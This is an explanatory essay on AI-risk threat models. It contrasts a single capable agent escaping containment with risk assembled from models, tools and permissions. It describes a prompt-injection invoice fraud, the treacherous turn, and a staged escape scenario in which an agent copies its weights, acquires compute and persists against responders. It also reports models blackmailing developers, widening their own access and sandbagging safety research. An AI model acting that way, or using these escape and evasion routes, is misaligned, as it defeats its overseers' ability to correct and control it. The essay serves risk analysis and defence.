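# Threat models of AI risk: a capable agent that escapes, or danger assembled from components

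## What a threat model is, and how the two accounts differ

A threat model is a stated account of what could cause harm, by what steps, under what conditions, and where someone could stop it. Researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems might cause a catastrophe work from different threat models. Some expect the danger to come from one very capable system that breaks through the limits its developers set. Others expect it to come from models, programs and access rights being gradually joined together, though none of them need be dangerous alone.

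Threat modeling is a computer security practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *threat modeling* defines it as risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a bounded entity, such as a piece of data, an application or a computing environment. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a guide for practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do that well enough?

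NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines the parts of a threat model. A threat source causes a sequence of threat events that leads to harm. Each event exploits a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system, procedure or organisation. The impact, or consequence, is the size of the resulting harm.

### An office assistant gains permissions

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. At first the model only drafts letters, and its text stays on the screen until a person copies it somewhere.

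Then the company connects the assistant to email. The model still only produces text, so other software must recognise a request to send a message, send it, and report the result back. This software is called the harness, and it gives the model instructions, memory, tools and permissions. A tool is a function that the model can call through the harness, such as sending an email or opening a file. An agent is a model that runs in this loop of requests and results, so that it can choose and carry out actions toward a goal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "scaffold" to mean the agent harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. Under either definition, the scaffold and the harness are outside the model, and the company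 can change them without retraining it.

In spring the company also gives the assistant access to its shared files, and in autumn it adds the right to make payments. Before each step, it tests the assistant in an isolated copy of its systems, with invented suppliers and no connection to the bank. This isolation is a containment boundary, a set of technical limits meant to keep an agent's actions inside a defined space. In daily use the boundary is weaker and consists mostly of permissions, such as access to one account and a payment limit of €5,000.

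Now suppose a stranger emails an invoice containing a sentence that tells the assistant to correct a supplier's bank details in the shared files. The assistant treats the sentence as an instruction and makes the change. A week later it pays a genuine bill from that supplier, and the money goes to the stranger. The source of the threat is the stranger, and the path runs from email to file to payment. The two vulnerabilities are that the assistant does not reliably distinguish text it should read from instructions it should follow, and that the payment step uses the bank details in the file without checking them. The consequence is a loss of up to €5,000 per bill until somebody notices.

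With email alone, the stranger could have done little more than provoke a foolish reply. NIST makes the general point that an attacker can exploit some vulnerabilities only after exploiting others, so analysts learn more by studying vulnerabilities together than one at a time.

A threat source need not be hostile. NIST counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as threat sources, along with attacks. In its example, a server could go offline because of a deliberate flood of traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrative mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Usage in AI is less settled. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) prefers "risk pathway modeling", arguing that "threat modeling" implies a threat actor and some AI risks have no clear one.

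His objection applies to one common formula. In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and threat as intent × capability. Taken literally, the formula gives zero whenever nobody intends harm, so an accident among well-behaved systems would carry no risk. The Federation offers the formula only as a heuristic, since attackers adapt and weaknesses shift in response to defences. NIST's wider sense of "threat source" avoids this problem, so both accounts of AI catastrophe can use the same vocabulary.

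### The escape model and the assembly model

In the escape model, one capable agent crosses a boundary meant to contain it and then causes harm. The usual cause is misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) classes such scenarios as active loss of control, in which the system itself works against human oversight. The argument for expecting this behavior is that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a strongly goal-directed agent will tend to seek them. In the office example, the assistant would find a flaw in the isolated test copy, use it to reach the real bank connection, and spend money on a purpose that nobody gave it. Agents did leave their test environments in 2026, so evidence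 as well as argument now supports the claim that an agent can cross the boundary.

On the assembly model, danger arises when people combine models, tools, permissions and agents that may each be safe alone. The invoice fraud is a small example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, describes a related class called structural risks. These are harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. A more ambitious version of the assembly model is "patchwork AGI", in which a network of narrower agents has artificial general intelligence, though no single agent in it does. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study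 of 272 experts, expected the next five years to bring many narrow "proto-agentic" systems rather than a single superintelligence, but the study's panel did not adopt this forecast as a finding.

The two accounts overlap. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates risks that emerge when a single agent interacts with its tools, memory and surroundings from risks that emerge when agents interact with each other. Both kinds of risk arise from combining components. The paper puts scheming, the covert pursuit of an unintended goal, in the first group. If that is right, the behaviour at the centre of the escape account depends partly on what people have attached to the model.

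The Federation of American Scientists observes that people in AI debates often argue about different things: a model, a deployed system, a market or a state. The table shows what follows from each choice in this case.

| | Escape model | Assembly model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous unit | One capable agent | The joined system of models, tools, permissions and agents |
| Where the danger starts | In the agent's abilities and unintended aims | At a connection, such as a new tool or a wider permission |
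| Visible warning | Probing of the boundary, deception in tests, rising scores on dangerous tasks | Spreading access, unmapped links, small faults that pass from one part to another |
| What to test | The agent's abilities and propensities (what it tends to do), and the strength of the boundary | The whole system with its real tools and permissions, and again after each change |
| Who could intervene | Chiefly the developer, before release or through containment | Also the deployer, the administrator who grants access, the tool supplier and the regulator |

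The two accounts also differ in how warning signs may be missed. An agent that conceals its aims may show few signs. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of 1973, which its planners coordinated in secret. In an assembled system, there may be many signs spread across different people, so that the email administrator sees some and the finance department sees others.

The two accounts also differ in where safeguards belong. For sudden loss of control, Chin puts them mainly upstream, for example by halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. For gradual loss of control, he puts them downstream, because people want generally capable AI and will not readily stop building it. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because these often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. Developers'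 safety plans therefore fit the escape model more easily, but this reflects what developers can address and is not evidence that escape is the more likely route to harm.

Much of the disagreement is about whether aligning each system is enough to keep AI under control. Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable and good safeguards might still contain a misaligned one. This claim is about a single system and its developer. On the assembly model, it does not extend to a collection of agents, because each agent may do what its own developer intended while the collection does something that none of the developers intended.

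### Four contrasts that can vary independently

The escape story usually involves one agent with a harmful aim that acts suddenly and outside ordinary operations, while the assembly story usually involves many parts that create danger gradually, within ordinary operations and without a harmful aim. These features can also occur in other combinations.

Suppose a company's AI assistant misreads an account number and sends €4,000 to the wrong firm. A single agent has caused the loss in a single moment, acting within its permissions and meaning no harm. Now suppose the only difference is that the company has divided the work among three agents, which read invoices, approve them and pay them. The first agent misreads the number, the other two do their jobs as designed, and the same €4,000 goes to the wrong firm.

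In another variation, there is still a single assistant, but the bank requires a manager's signature. The assistant finds the manager's password in the shared files and uses it to sign. It has left ordinary operations, though it was only trying to finish its task. The pace alone could also change, with the assistant overpaying by €80 a week for a year, always below the amount that anyone reviews. Finally, the assistant might send the €4,000 on purpose, because training left it with a goal that the money would serve. To an auditor, this payment would look the same as the mistake, since both are single transfers within the assistant's permissions.

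Four two-way contrasts allow sixteen combinations, and the familiar versions of the two accounts occupy two of them.

The two accounts differ over the AI's aims, but an escape does not require malice. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" very broadly. The assistant that borrowed the password meant no harm, but it may well have recognized that the company would object, in which case it would come close to meeting the definition. Chin likewise holds that sudden loss of control does not require the AI to intend catastrophe, only to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in one.

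### Sorting catastrophic risks by dimension

Chin has published a scheme for making such distinctions. He describes six commonly discussed AI catastrophes, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and geopolitical conflict, along seven dimensions. Two of the six, sudden and gradual loss of control, correspond roughly to the escape and assembly models.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
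|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate misuse or accident | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | AI succeeds at something unwanted, or fails at something wanted | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both as the origin | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | A direct causal chain, or feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
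| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | A direct effect, or an effect of an effect | First-order | Variable |

In his own summary, Chin rates gradual loss of control as "competent" for competency and "first-order" for order, instead of "variable" for both. He acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and he assigns no probabilities.

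Polarity matches the contrast between one agent and many parts, and intent roughly matches the contrast over aims. The scheme has no dimension for pace, which appears only in the names of the risks, or for whether the harm arises inside ordinary operations. Linearity is separate from polarity. In the office example, three agents that read, approve and pay in turn form a linear sequence. A single agent that rereads its own faulty notes each morning and adds to them creates a feedback loop, which is non-linear. Among Chin's six risks, every one he rates single-agent is linear and the only multi-agent one is non-linear, but six examples are too few to establish that the two properties go together.

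Pace also covers two durations: how long the dangerous conditions take to form, and how long the harm takes once it begins. Chin cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. In less than half an hour, US share indices fell, wiping out almost $1 trillion of market value, and then rebounded. A single large sell order had set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. The crash took minutes, but the move to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. A threat model should therefore state the two durations separately. Philosophers' division of AI catastrophes into decisive and accumulative ones raises the same issue.

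### Why a capability is a source of risk

Both accounts involve capable AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts and class model capabilities as sources of risk rather than as the risk itself, because a higher test score does not cause harm on its own. Harm also depends on who or what uses the capability, the target's defences and the setting. For the same reason, they assess the whole system, including its tools, scaffolding and interfaces, rather than the model alone.

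The model in the office was as good at filling in a payment form in spring as in autumn, but in spring it had no payment tool, so the skill could not lose the company any money. In autumn it could lose €5,000 at a time, and an administrator could raise that to €50,000 by changing one setting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists similar barriers at the scale of civilisation: permissions may constrain a poorly aligned system, developers may never deploy a dangerous capability, and people may contain a serious failure.

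Defenders of the escape model can reply that a sufficiently capable agent would defeat every such barrier, so capability alone nearly determines the risk. Chin remarks that people who argue for sudden loss of control typically skip the concrete physical steps and treat catastrophe as the default outcome once superintelligence exists. The reply is coherent, but it needs evidence about the barriers as well as separate evidence about the agent's ability.

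Capability tests remain useful on either account. Shah and colleagues use them to argue that a model is unable to do a dangerous thing and so needs no safeguards against doing it. If the model hasn't changed since testing, this argument is only as reliable as the tests. Once somebody adds tools or other agents, the argument also needs a reason to think that the additions don't supply the capability the model lacked.

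Chin adopts a definition of a risk source that covers both possibilities, since it refers to an element that "alone or in combination" can give rise to risk. But combinations are hard to assess. Jackson and colleagues note that a risk model with five factors contains ten pairs that may be correlated, and one with ten factors contains forty-five. Most current risk models are built on the assumption that the factors are independent, which the workshop report considers rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Assuming independence therefore excludes much of what the assembly model is about.

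## How a single capable agent is expected to break out and cause harm

In early versions of the escape model, the machine had no tools and could only exchange text with the people who had built it. Writers asked whether it could persuade them to let it out, and later why it would try. Researchers now apply the model mostly to agents that companies run on their own networks and that already have tools and permissions.

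### From the AI box to the containment guidelines

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued against a common proposal to keep an AI in sealed hardware until its programmers are convinced that it is safe. He said that a mind that thinks faster and better than a human could persuade the programmers to release it, however good the hardware. When people objected that they could always refuse, he offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours. The other person would play a gatekeeper with sole power to release the AI, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 if he failed to persuade them.

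Yudkowsky ran the test twice that year, against Nathan Russell in March and, for $20, against David McFadzean in July. He then wrote rules for later players. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up but may resist by any means, including simply refusing to be convinced. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists five tests by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, in which gatekeepers sometimes released the AI.

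Yudkowsky rightly calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The secrecy rule prevents anyone from checking what persuaded the gatekeepers, and letting a fictional AI out of a chat room has few consequences. At most, the tests show that one person can sometimes persuade another who had resolved to refuse. Each test also used a single gatekeeper. Yudkowsky suggested that others try a committee, and a real organisation could require one.

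His test assumed an AI that was trying to leave. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gave a reason to expect this even from a system with a harmless goal. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

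Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the argument as two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent that only calculates digits of pi would have a reason to resist being switched off even if it didn't fear death, because it would calculate fewer digits. Bostrom disliked calling such goals "drives" because the word suggests a psychological tug, and he noted that nobody says people have a drive to file tax returns, though most file them to avoid trouble.

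He also qualified both theses. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easy each would be to build. Convergence depends on circumstances. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily acquire or use them, or for a latecomer whose competitors already hold them. But even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made exactly 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued more.

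Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) arranged these ideas into a sequence of events. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. In the second, the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement. In the third, it prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and escapes human control if it needs to. In the fourth, it acts openly.

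In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom describes what he calls the treacherous turn. Researchers test an AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. They release it, and it turns on them once it is strong enough to succeed. If that can happen, good behaviour in the sandbox is weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous AI that is waiting for its chance would behave well too. The AI need not have been deceitful from the beginning. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It pursues that goal by being helpful until it can implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain instead.

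By 2017 computer scientists were treating AI containment as an engineering problem. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) took as a working assumption that an AI would have the drives Omohundro described. They added that if his theory is false, it still gives an upper bound on how difficult containment is. They searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They also thought that disconnecting the computer from the internet was not enough, because an AI could still tamper with its tests, its monitors or the hardware.

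They mainly recommended combining several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one would not open the others, and adding tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down if it behaves dangerously. They also worried that if a container is too awkward to work in, researchers will eventually break part of it to get a job done. They regarded containment as a temporary measure that lets researchers test an AI until it has other safety properties, such as not resisting correction.

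### Agents that start on the inside

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that a developer's own research agents often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies also tend to use their most capable models internally before anyone outside sees them. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model.

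*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares an agent in this position to an employee who misuses authorised access. Like the office assistant in daily use, the agent is confined mostly by its permissions, and it may cross that boundary by using a permission it already has beyond its intended purpose.

Delaney and colleagues argue that harm requires means, motive and opportunity, three conditions borrowed from criminal investigation. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, applied the same test to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating by itself without human approval or knowledge. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*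 (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures.

This is the best outside assessment of the escape model so far, though the companies took part on terms that favoured them. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving its non-public information for release, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend. The finding is also becoming outdated, since METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to rise substantially within months and developers have since released stronger models.

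Developers now treat escape as one of several routes to harm. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, and persistent rogue deployment inside the company. By August the list had grown to eight pathways, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the later report, describes them. Only self-exfiltration requires the model to leave without authorisation. In others, the model stays inside the company and quietly underperforms on safety research or corrupts the training data of its successors.

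### Six stages from a wrong aim to large-scale harm

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of this scenario as a short hypothetical, in which each step depends on a condition that could fail. An agent works inside a developer's research systems. A routine update changes what the agent is rewarded for, and it starts to favour its own continuation. It recognises that the next evaluation may lead researchers to modify it or shut it down. Over several weeks it obtains extra computing power and copies its weights to outside servers. When researchers try to isolate it, other copies are already running, and those copies later earn money to pay for more computing power.

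The agent must first have an aim that differs from the intended one and is strong enough to steer its actions. This threat would not arise if training reliably produced the intended aim, or if the agent accepted correction whatever its aim, but neither is yet dependable. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes that models in research settings have blackmailed their developers and covertly widened their own access. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. People are more likely to post an alarming conversation than a dull one, so the count is a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs, though it does show that it occurs in ordinary use.

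Next, the agent must recognize that it is an AI under test, that people can modify it, and roughly what its limits are. Without that knowledge, it has no basis for behaving differently under observation, so a treacherous turn cannot happen. Developers can withhold some of this knowledge. For example, Babcock and colleagues proposed internal barriers that would keep an AI from learning which tripwires exist. Developers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of concealment.

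The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that this stage is likely. *Treacherous Turn* quotes his argument that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to learn to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes complicated. Anthropic relies on a related claim, that its current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the most important claim in the August report, because much of the rest treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it. If the claim is wrong, several of the company's other reassurances fail too. An agent that crosses a boundary only to finish its task could skip this stage, though, because it has nothing to hide until somebody objects.

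To cross the boundary, the agent needs a weakness it can exploit in software, permissions or a person's judgement. Barriers that differ in kind, narrow permissions and prompt repairs make such a weakness less likely. Internal research agents are harder to contain because their work requires access that containment would remove. Delaney and colleagues note that an agent that automates AI research will need extensive access to code, training infrastructure and computing power.

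Outside the boundary, the agent needs resources, which can cost little. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent might produce five million tokens (fragments of words) a day, for about $75. An agent that could keep buying access to commercial models would not have to take its own weights with it. But it would depend on the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, and they could cut it off if they noticed it. Experts interviewed by Bollinger's team warned that a rogue agent's computing use is hard to tell from legitimate automated traffic.

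Persistence means that the agent keeps running after people discover it and respond. It needs copies or access that the responders do not find. The responders need to revoke accounts, delete copies and rebuild affected systems faster than the agent can spread. METR judged that agents fell short at this stage in early 2026. Bostrom's analysis suggests that the original program need not survive, because software can duplicate itself and the copies could continue to pursue the agent's goal.

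An agent that escapes must still gain enough power to cause large-scale harm. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that even if a reckless company let its AI escape easily, the AI would still face the hard problem of outcompeting humanity. *Superintelligence 8* lists abilities Bostrom thought relevant, including strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technological research. He called such an ability a superpower only if the AI exceeded the rest of civilisation combined in it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that greater intelligence need not bring a matching increase in power, arguing that large increases in brain size before humans appeared had brought no comparable gain. Ordinary defences, institutions that act early, or other AI systems working for the defenders could also stop an escaped agent at this stage.

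Greater ability makes nearly all six conditions in the chain more likely, so the probability of the whole chain can rise steeply. If each condition had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If each chance were 80%, the probability would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%, roughly seventeen times as high. Redwood Research similarly expects risk to climb quickly, because more capable systems are more likely to be seriously misaligned, receive more access and use it more effectively.

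It roughly estimates how risk rises with capability, assuming that the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. AIs that triple the speed of AI research would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure rises to 5% for AIs that make the research ten times faster, and to 25% for AIs that can only just automate it fully. These are one organisation's guesses, which it calls very uncertain.

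### A rogue agent profiled as a threat actor

Bollinger and colleagues describe an escaped agent the way security analysts often describe an attacker they have not yet caught. They use the Diamond Model, a standard template whose four corners are adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. They chose it because it relies on what analysts can observe and can be used when some information is missing. They also interviewed 14 experts from fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigation.

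| Corner of the model | Profile of a power-seeking agent |
|---|---|
| Adversary | A highly capable model, perhaps with copies that share its goals. It has no associates or ideology to trace, but it has a lineage: the developer, the training and the first deployment |
| Capability | Long software tasks, persuasive writing and multi-step plans, all of which may improve as it gains computing power |
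| Infrastructure | Computing power, network access, money and somewhere to store its memory or weights |
| Victim | First the developer, then cloud and financial companies, then the public. The agent picks them for their resources, so the harm is incidental |

The template fits AI agents poorly in places. Analysts usually identify a human group by its contacts and communications and infer its intent from its beliefs, but an agent's intent depends on training that outsiders may not be able to inspect. Human campaigns also take weeks or months, whereas an agent might gather resources in hours.

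Bollinger and colleagues warn that their own term for an AI system, "threat actor", risks treating it as human-like, and that phrases such as "pursuing goals" or "evading detection" imply intentions that may not match the computation underneath. They cite critics who compare such language to 1970s research that credited apes with more linguistic ability than the evidence supported. They keep the terms because analysts already share them, and they take no position on machine minds. Their warning applies most to the adversary corner, where they describe the agent's intent as preserving its goal. An investigator can check a server bill or a network record against the facts, but has no comparable way to check the agent's intent.

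The paper also describes a second profile, for an agent that never escapes. An institution, such as a defence ministry, gives an AI system wide authority over logistics, and the system optimises its assigned metrics further than its commanders intended. All its access is legitimate. Today's AI systems already have the abilities this requires, so the paper recommends prioritising its detection in the near term. The two profiles can also merge, if a system that has drifted inside an institution starts to acquire resources outside it. In June 2026 the paper described its framework as untested, because nobody had confirmed a real case. The escapes from test environments that year have since given analysts incidents to compare with the framework.

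### Many attempts at one boundary

A boundary that nearly always holds can still fail if enough agents run behind it. Let p be the probability that a single run crosses the boundary. The run stays inside with probability 1 − p. If n runs are independent, they all stay inside with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one crossing is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a probability p = 1/10,000 of crossing the boundary, the chance that all n = 20,000 runs stay inside is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135, so the chance of at least one crossing is about 86%. Two hundred employees who each start ten tasks a day would reach 20,000 runs in ten working days. To keep the chance of any crossing below 1% over that many runs, p would have to be at most about one in two million.

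Small-scale testing would probably miss the problem. If p is 1/10,000, a developer that ran 1,000 independent trials would see no crossing about 90% of the time.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for another. That assumption fails if runs can communicate. Suppose a crossing requires two separate discoveries, and a run has a 1 in 100 chance of making each. A run working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making both, so 500 isolated runs have about a 5% chance of producing a crossing. If the runs can leave notes in a shared memory, one run can make the first discovery and a much later run can add the second. The chance over the same 500 runs then rises to about 99%, even though no single run has become more capable.

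Independence can also fail without communication, because the runs share a model and a boundary. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the boundary has a serious flaw that each run would exploit with probability 1/100, and that no run can cross without it. The average p is still 1/10,000, but the chance of at least one crossing in 20,000 runs is now only about 1%, and if the flaw exists, about 200 runs will cross. Someone who knew only the average could not tell this case from one with independent runs, although regular single crossings and a rare mass failure call for different precautions.

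Repeated attempts also help the defenders. If monitors catch one attempt in 100, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 independent attempts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic makes a similar argument in its August report. A model that causes harm will probably try many times, some attempts will occur where the company is watching, and staff will respond once they see one. The argument is strongest for slow, reversible harm. If a model copies its weights outside the company on an early attempt, catching a later attempt does not remove the copy.

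### Whether the model needs a unified goal-seeker

Most of the story assumes a single agent that keeps the same aim from the first stage to the last. Critics doubt that language models work this way. A model may begin each task with new instructions and no memory of the previous one, and its behaviour can vary with the wording of a request. Bostrom himself noted that an agent may only "have" a set of motivations if they are integrated with the way it makes decisions. In Eric Drexler's alternative, many systems, each limited to particular tasks, together supply general capability without a unified agent.

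Defenders of the escape model reply that training is producing more persistent agents. Developers increasingly reward models for completing tasks with many steps, a method known as long-horizon reinforcement learning. To complete a task lasting several days, an agent has to keep pursuing its goal through interruptions, recover from setbacks and obtain whatever it lacks. Redwood Research expects more of AI's future capability to come from such training and expects misalignment to become more likely as a result, though it states this in passing, as a forecast rather than a measured result.

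An agent can also persist at a task without having an aim that outlasts it. Anthropic's August report, as the commentary summarises it, attributes the misalignment the company has seen to models trying to do well at the task in front of them. That motive is enough for an agent to cross a boundary, which can happen within a single run. To survive a determined response and cause large-scale harm, an agent would need an aim that lasted for weeks or months and that many copies shared. The objection is therefore weak against the claim that agents will cross boundaries, and considerably stronger against the claim that a crossing will lead to catastrophe.

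## How general capability could be assembled from many systems

In the escape model, a single agent has every ability it needs. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could get the same range of abilities from many limited systems working together. Later writers developed this idea into patchwork AGI.

### Drexler's AI services

Researchers had usually pictured a superintelligent system as a mind pursuing goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler traced this picture to an idealised model of human decision-making. He started instead from how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and from the tasks those systems perform. He called the systems services. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary with the same title, described a service as delivering a limited result using limited resources in a limited time. Superhuman translation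 would count, as would an agent that learns a bounded task by trial and error. In Drexler's scheme, agents are therefore one kind of product, but progress does not depend on them.

Narrow services could add up to general ability because making new services is a task that AI can perform. Suppose the company in the office example starts importing goods and needs to check customs forms. In the escape model, its assistant would be capable enough to learn the job, while in Drexler's model the company would ask a development service for a customs checker. The development service gathers old forms, trains a new model or combines existing ones, tests the result and stops. If it can build a service for any task, the whole collection can do any task. Drexler called such a collection Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. AI research also consists of tasks, so services could speed up AI progress without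 any one system rewriting itself.

Rohin Shah gives two reasons CAIS might be safer than a single general agent. A service with a limited task gains little from acquiring resources, unless they help before the task ends. Services also exchange information through defined channels, so people can see what each one received even if they cannot see how it reached its answer. But Drexler warns in his report that services could make dangerous agents easier to build and could empower malicious users.

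After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler revisited the report and stressed that it adds to concerns about agents rather than replacing them. He thought that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably, in a world of AI services. His work therefore does not support the view that an agent cannot escape.

### Ngo's collective of general agents

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, considered a collective whose members are each generally intelligent. He argued that developers who had trained one such system would have strong reasons to copy it many times, to get more work done, and to connect the copies so that they could share what they learned. Ngo compared this to human history, where humans became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of people built up knowledge together, not because one person was clever enough to take over the world.

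Ngo then compared a collective with a single mind that could do the same amount of intellectual work. Members of a collective need a common language, which people may be able to read, whereas the parts of a single trained system may exchange information in a form that nobody can interpret. The collective loses this advantage if developers don't limit how fast its members exchange data.

A collective can also reorganise itself, as a firm can change its reporting lines. The parts of a single mind are harder to rearrange because training shaped them together, but for the same reason they probably work together more efficiently. Ngo thought that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating.

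Correcting a collective could be harder than correcting a single system, which developers can retrain if it has the wrong goal. If a hundred agents produce a bad result together, developers must first work out which of them contributed to it. Ngo expected a collective to be less goal-directed than a single mind, because its members may have conflicting goals, but he warned that competition between them could push the group towards dangerous behaviour. He concluded that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the members, and that for a given training method it is unclear whether a collective or a single system is safer.

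The difference between one mind and many is sometimes a matter of description. A hundred copies of a model that constantly share a memory could be called one agent or a hundred. Whether the copies share a goal and whether people could disconnect them from each other matter more for a threat model than how the copies are counted.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the idea to the kinds of agents that companies already sell. It defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that AGI may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of this standard.

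The argument begins with the uneven abilities of AI models. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Harnesses can add to this unevenness. For example, one built for legal research might contain legal databases and a lawyer's working method, which would make the agent better at law but perhaps less useful for anything else. As companies build more such products, there will be more agents with different strengths.

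These agents can combine their strengths only if they can communicate, so the hypothesis depends on shared standards. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills.

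The network also needs a way to route each task to a suitable agent. In many designs this is the job of an orchestrator, a program or agent that splits a task and assigns the pieces. The paper's example is a financial analysis report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
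3. Agent D runs code on the figures to analyse trends, taking the market news into account.
4. Agent A combines the results into a report.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the four agents together have an ability, financial analysis, that none of them has alone.

The example explains routing well, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The agents differ mostly in their tools: B can search, C can parse documents and D can run code. One capable agent with all these tools might be able to write the report by itself. Stronger evidence would be a network that can do something no single agent could do even with every tool in the network. We would need measurements to know how often that happens.

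A company can give its agent a search tool, but not another firm's confidential records or a bank's authority to move money. Better training does not remove these limits on access, so a network might need several members even if one model had all the necessary skills.

A patchwork might not need a central orchestrator. Agents could look up other agents in a directory and borrow or buy the skills they lack. Tomašev and colleagues compare some networks to firms, which act as a unit, and others to financial markets, where prices coordinate people who each follow their own incentives. They also expect AI networks to have advantages over human organisations. Agents can exchange large amounts of information quickly, and one coordinator may be able to deal with every member directly, which would reduce the need for layers of management.

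### The economic argument for many agents

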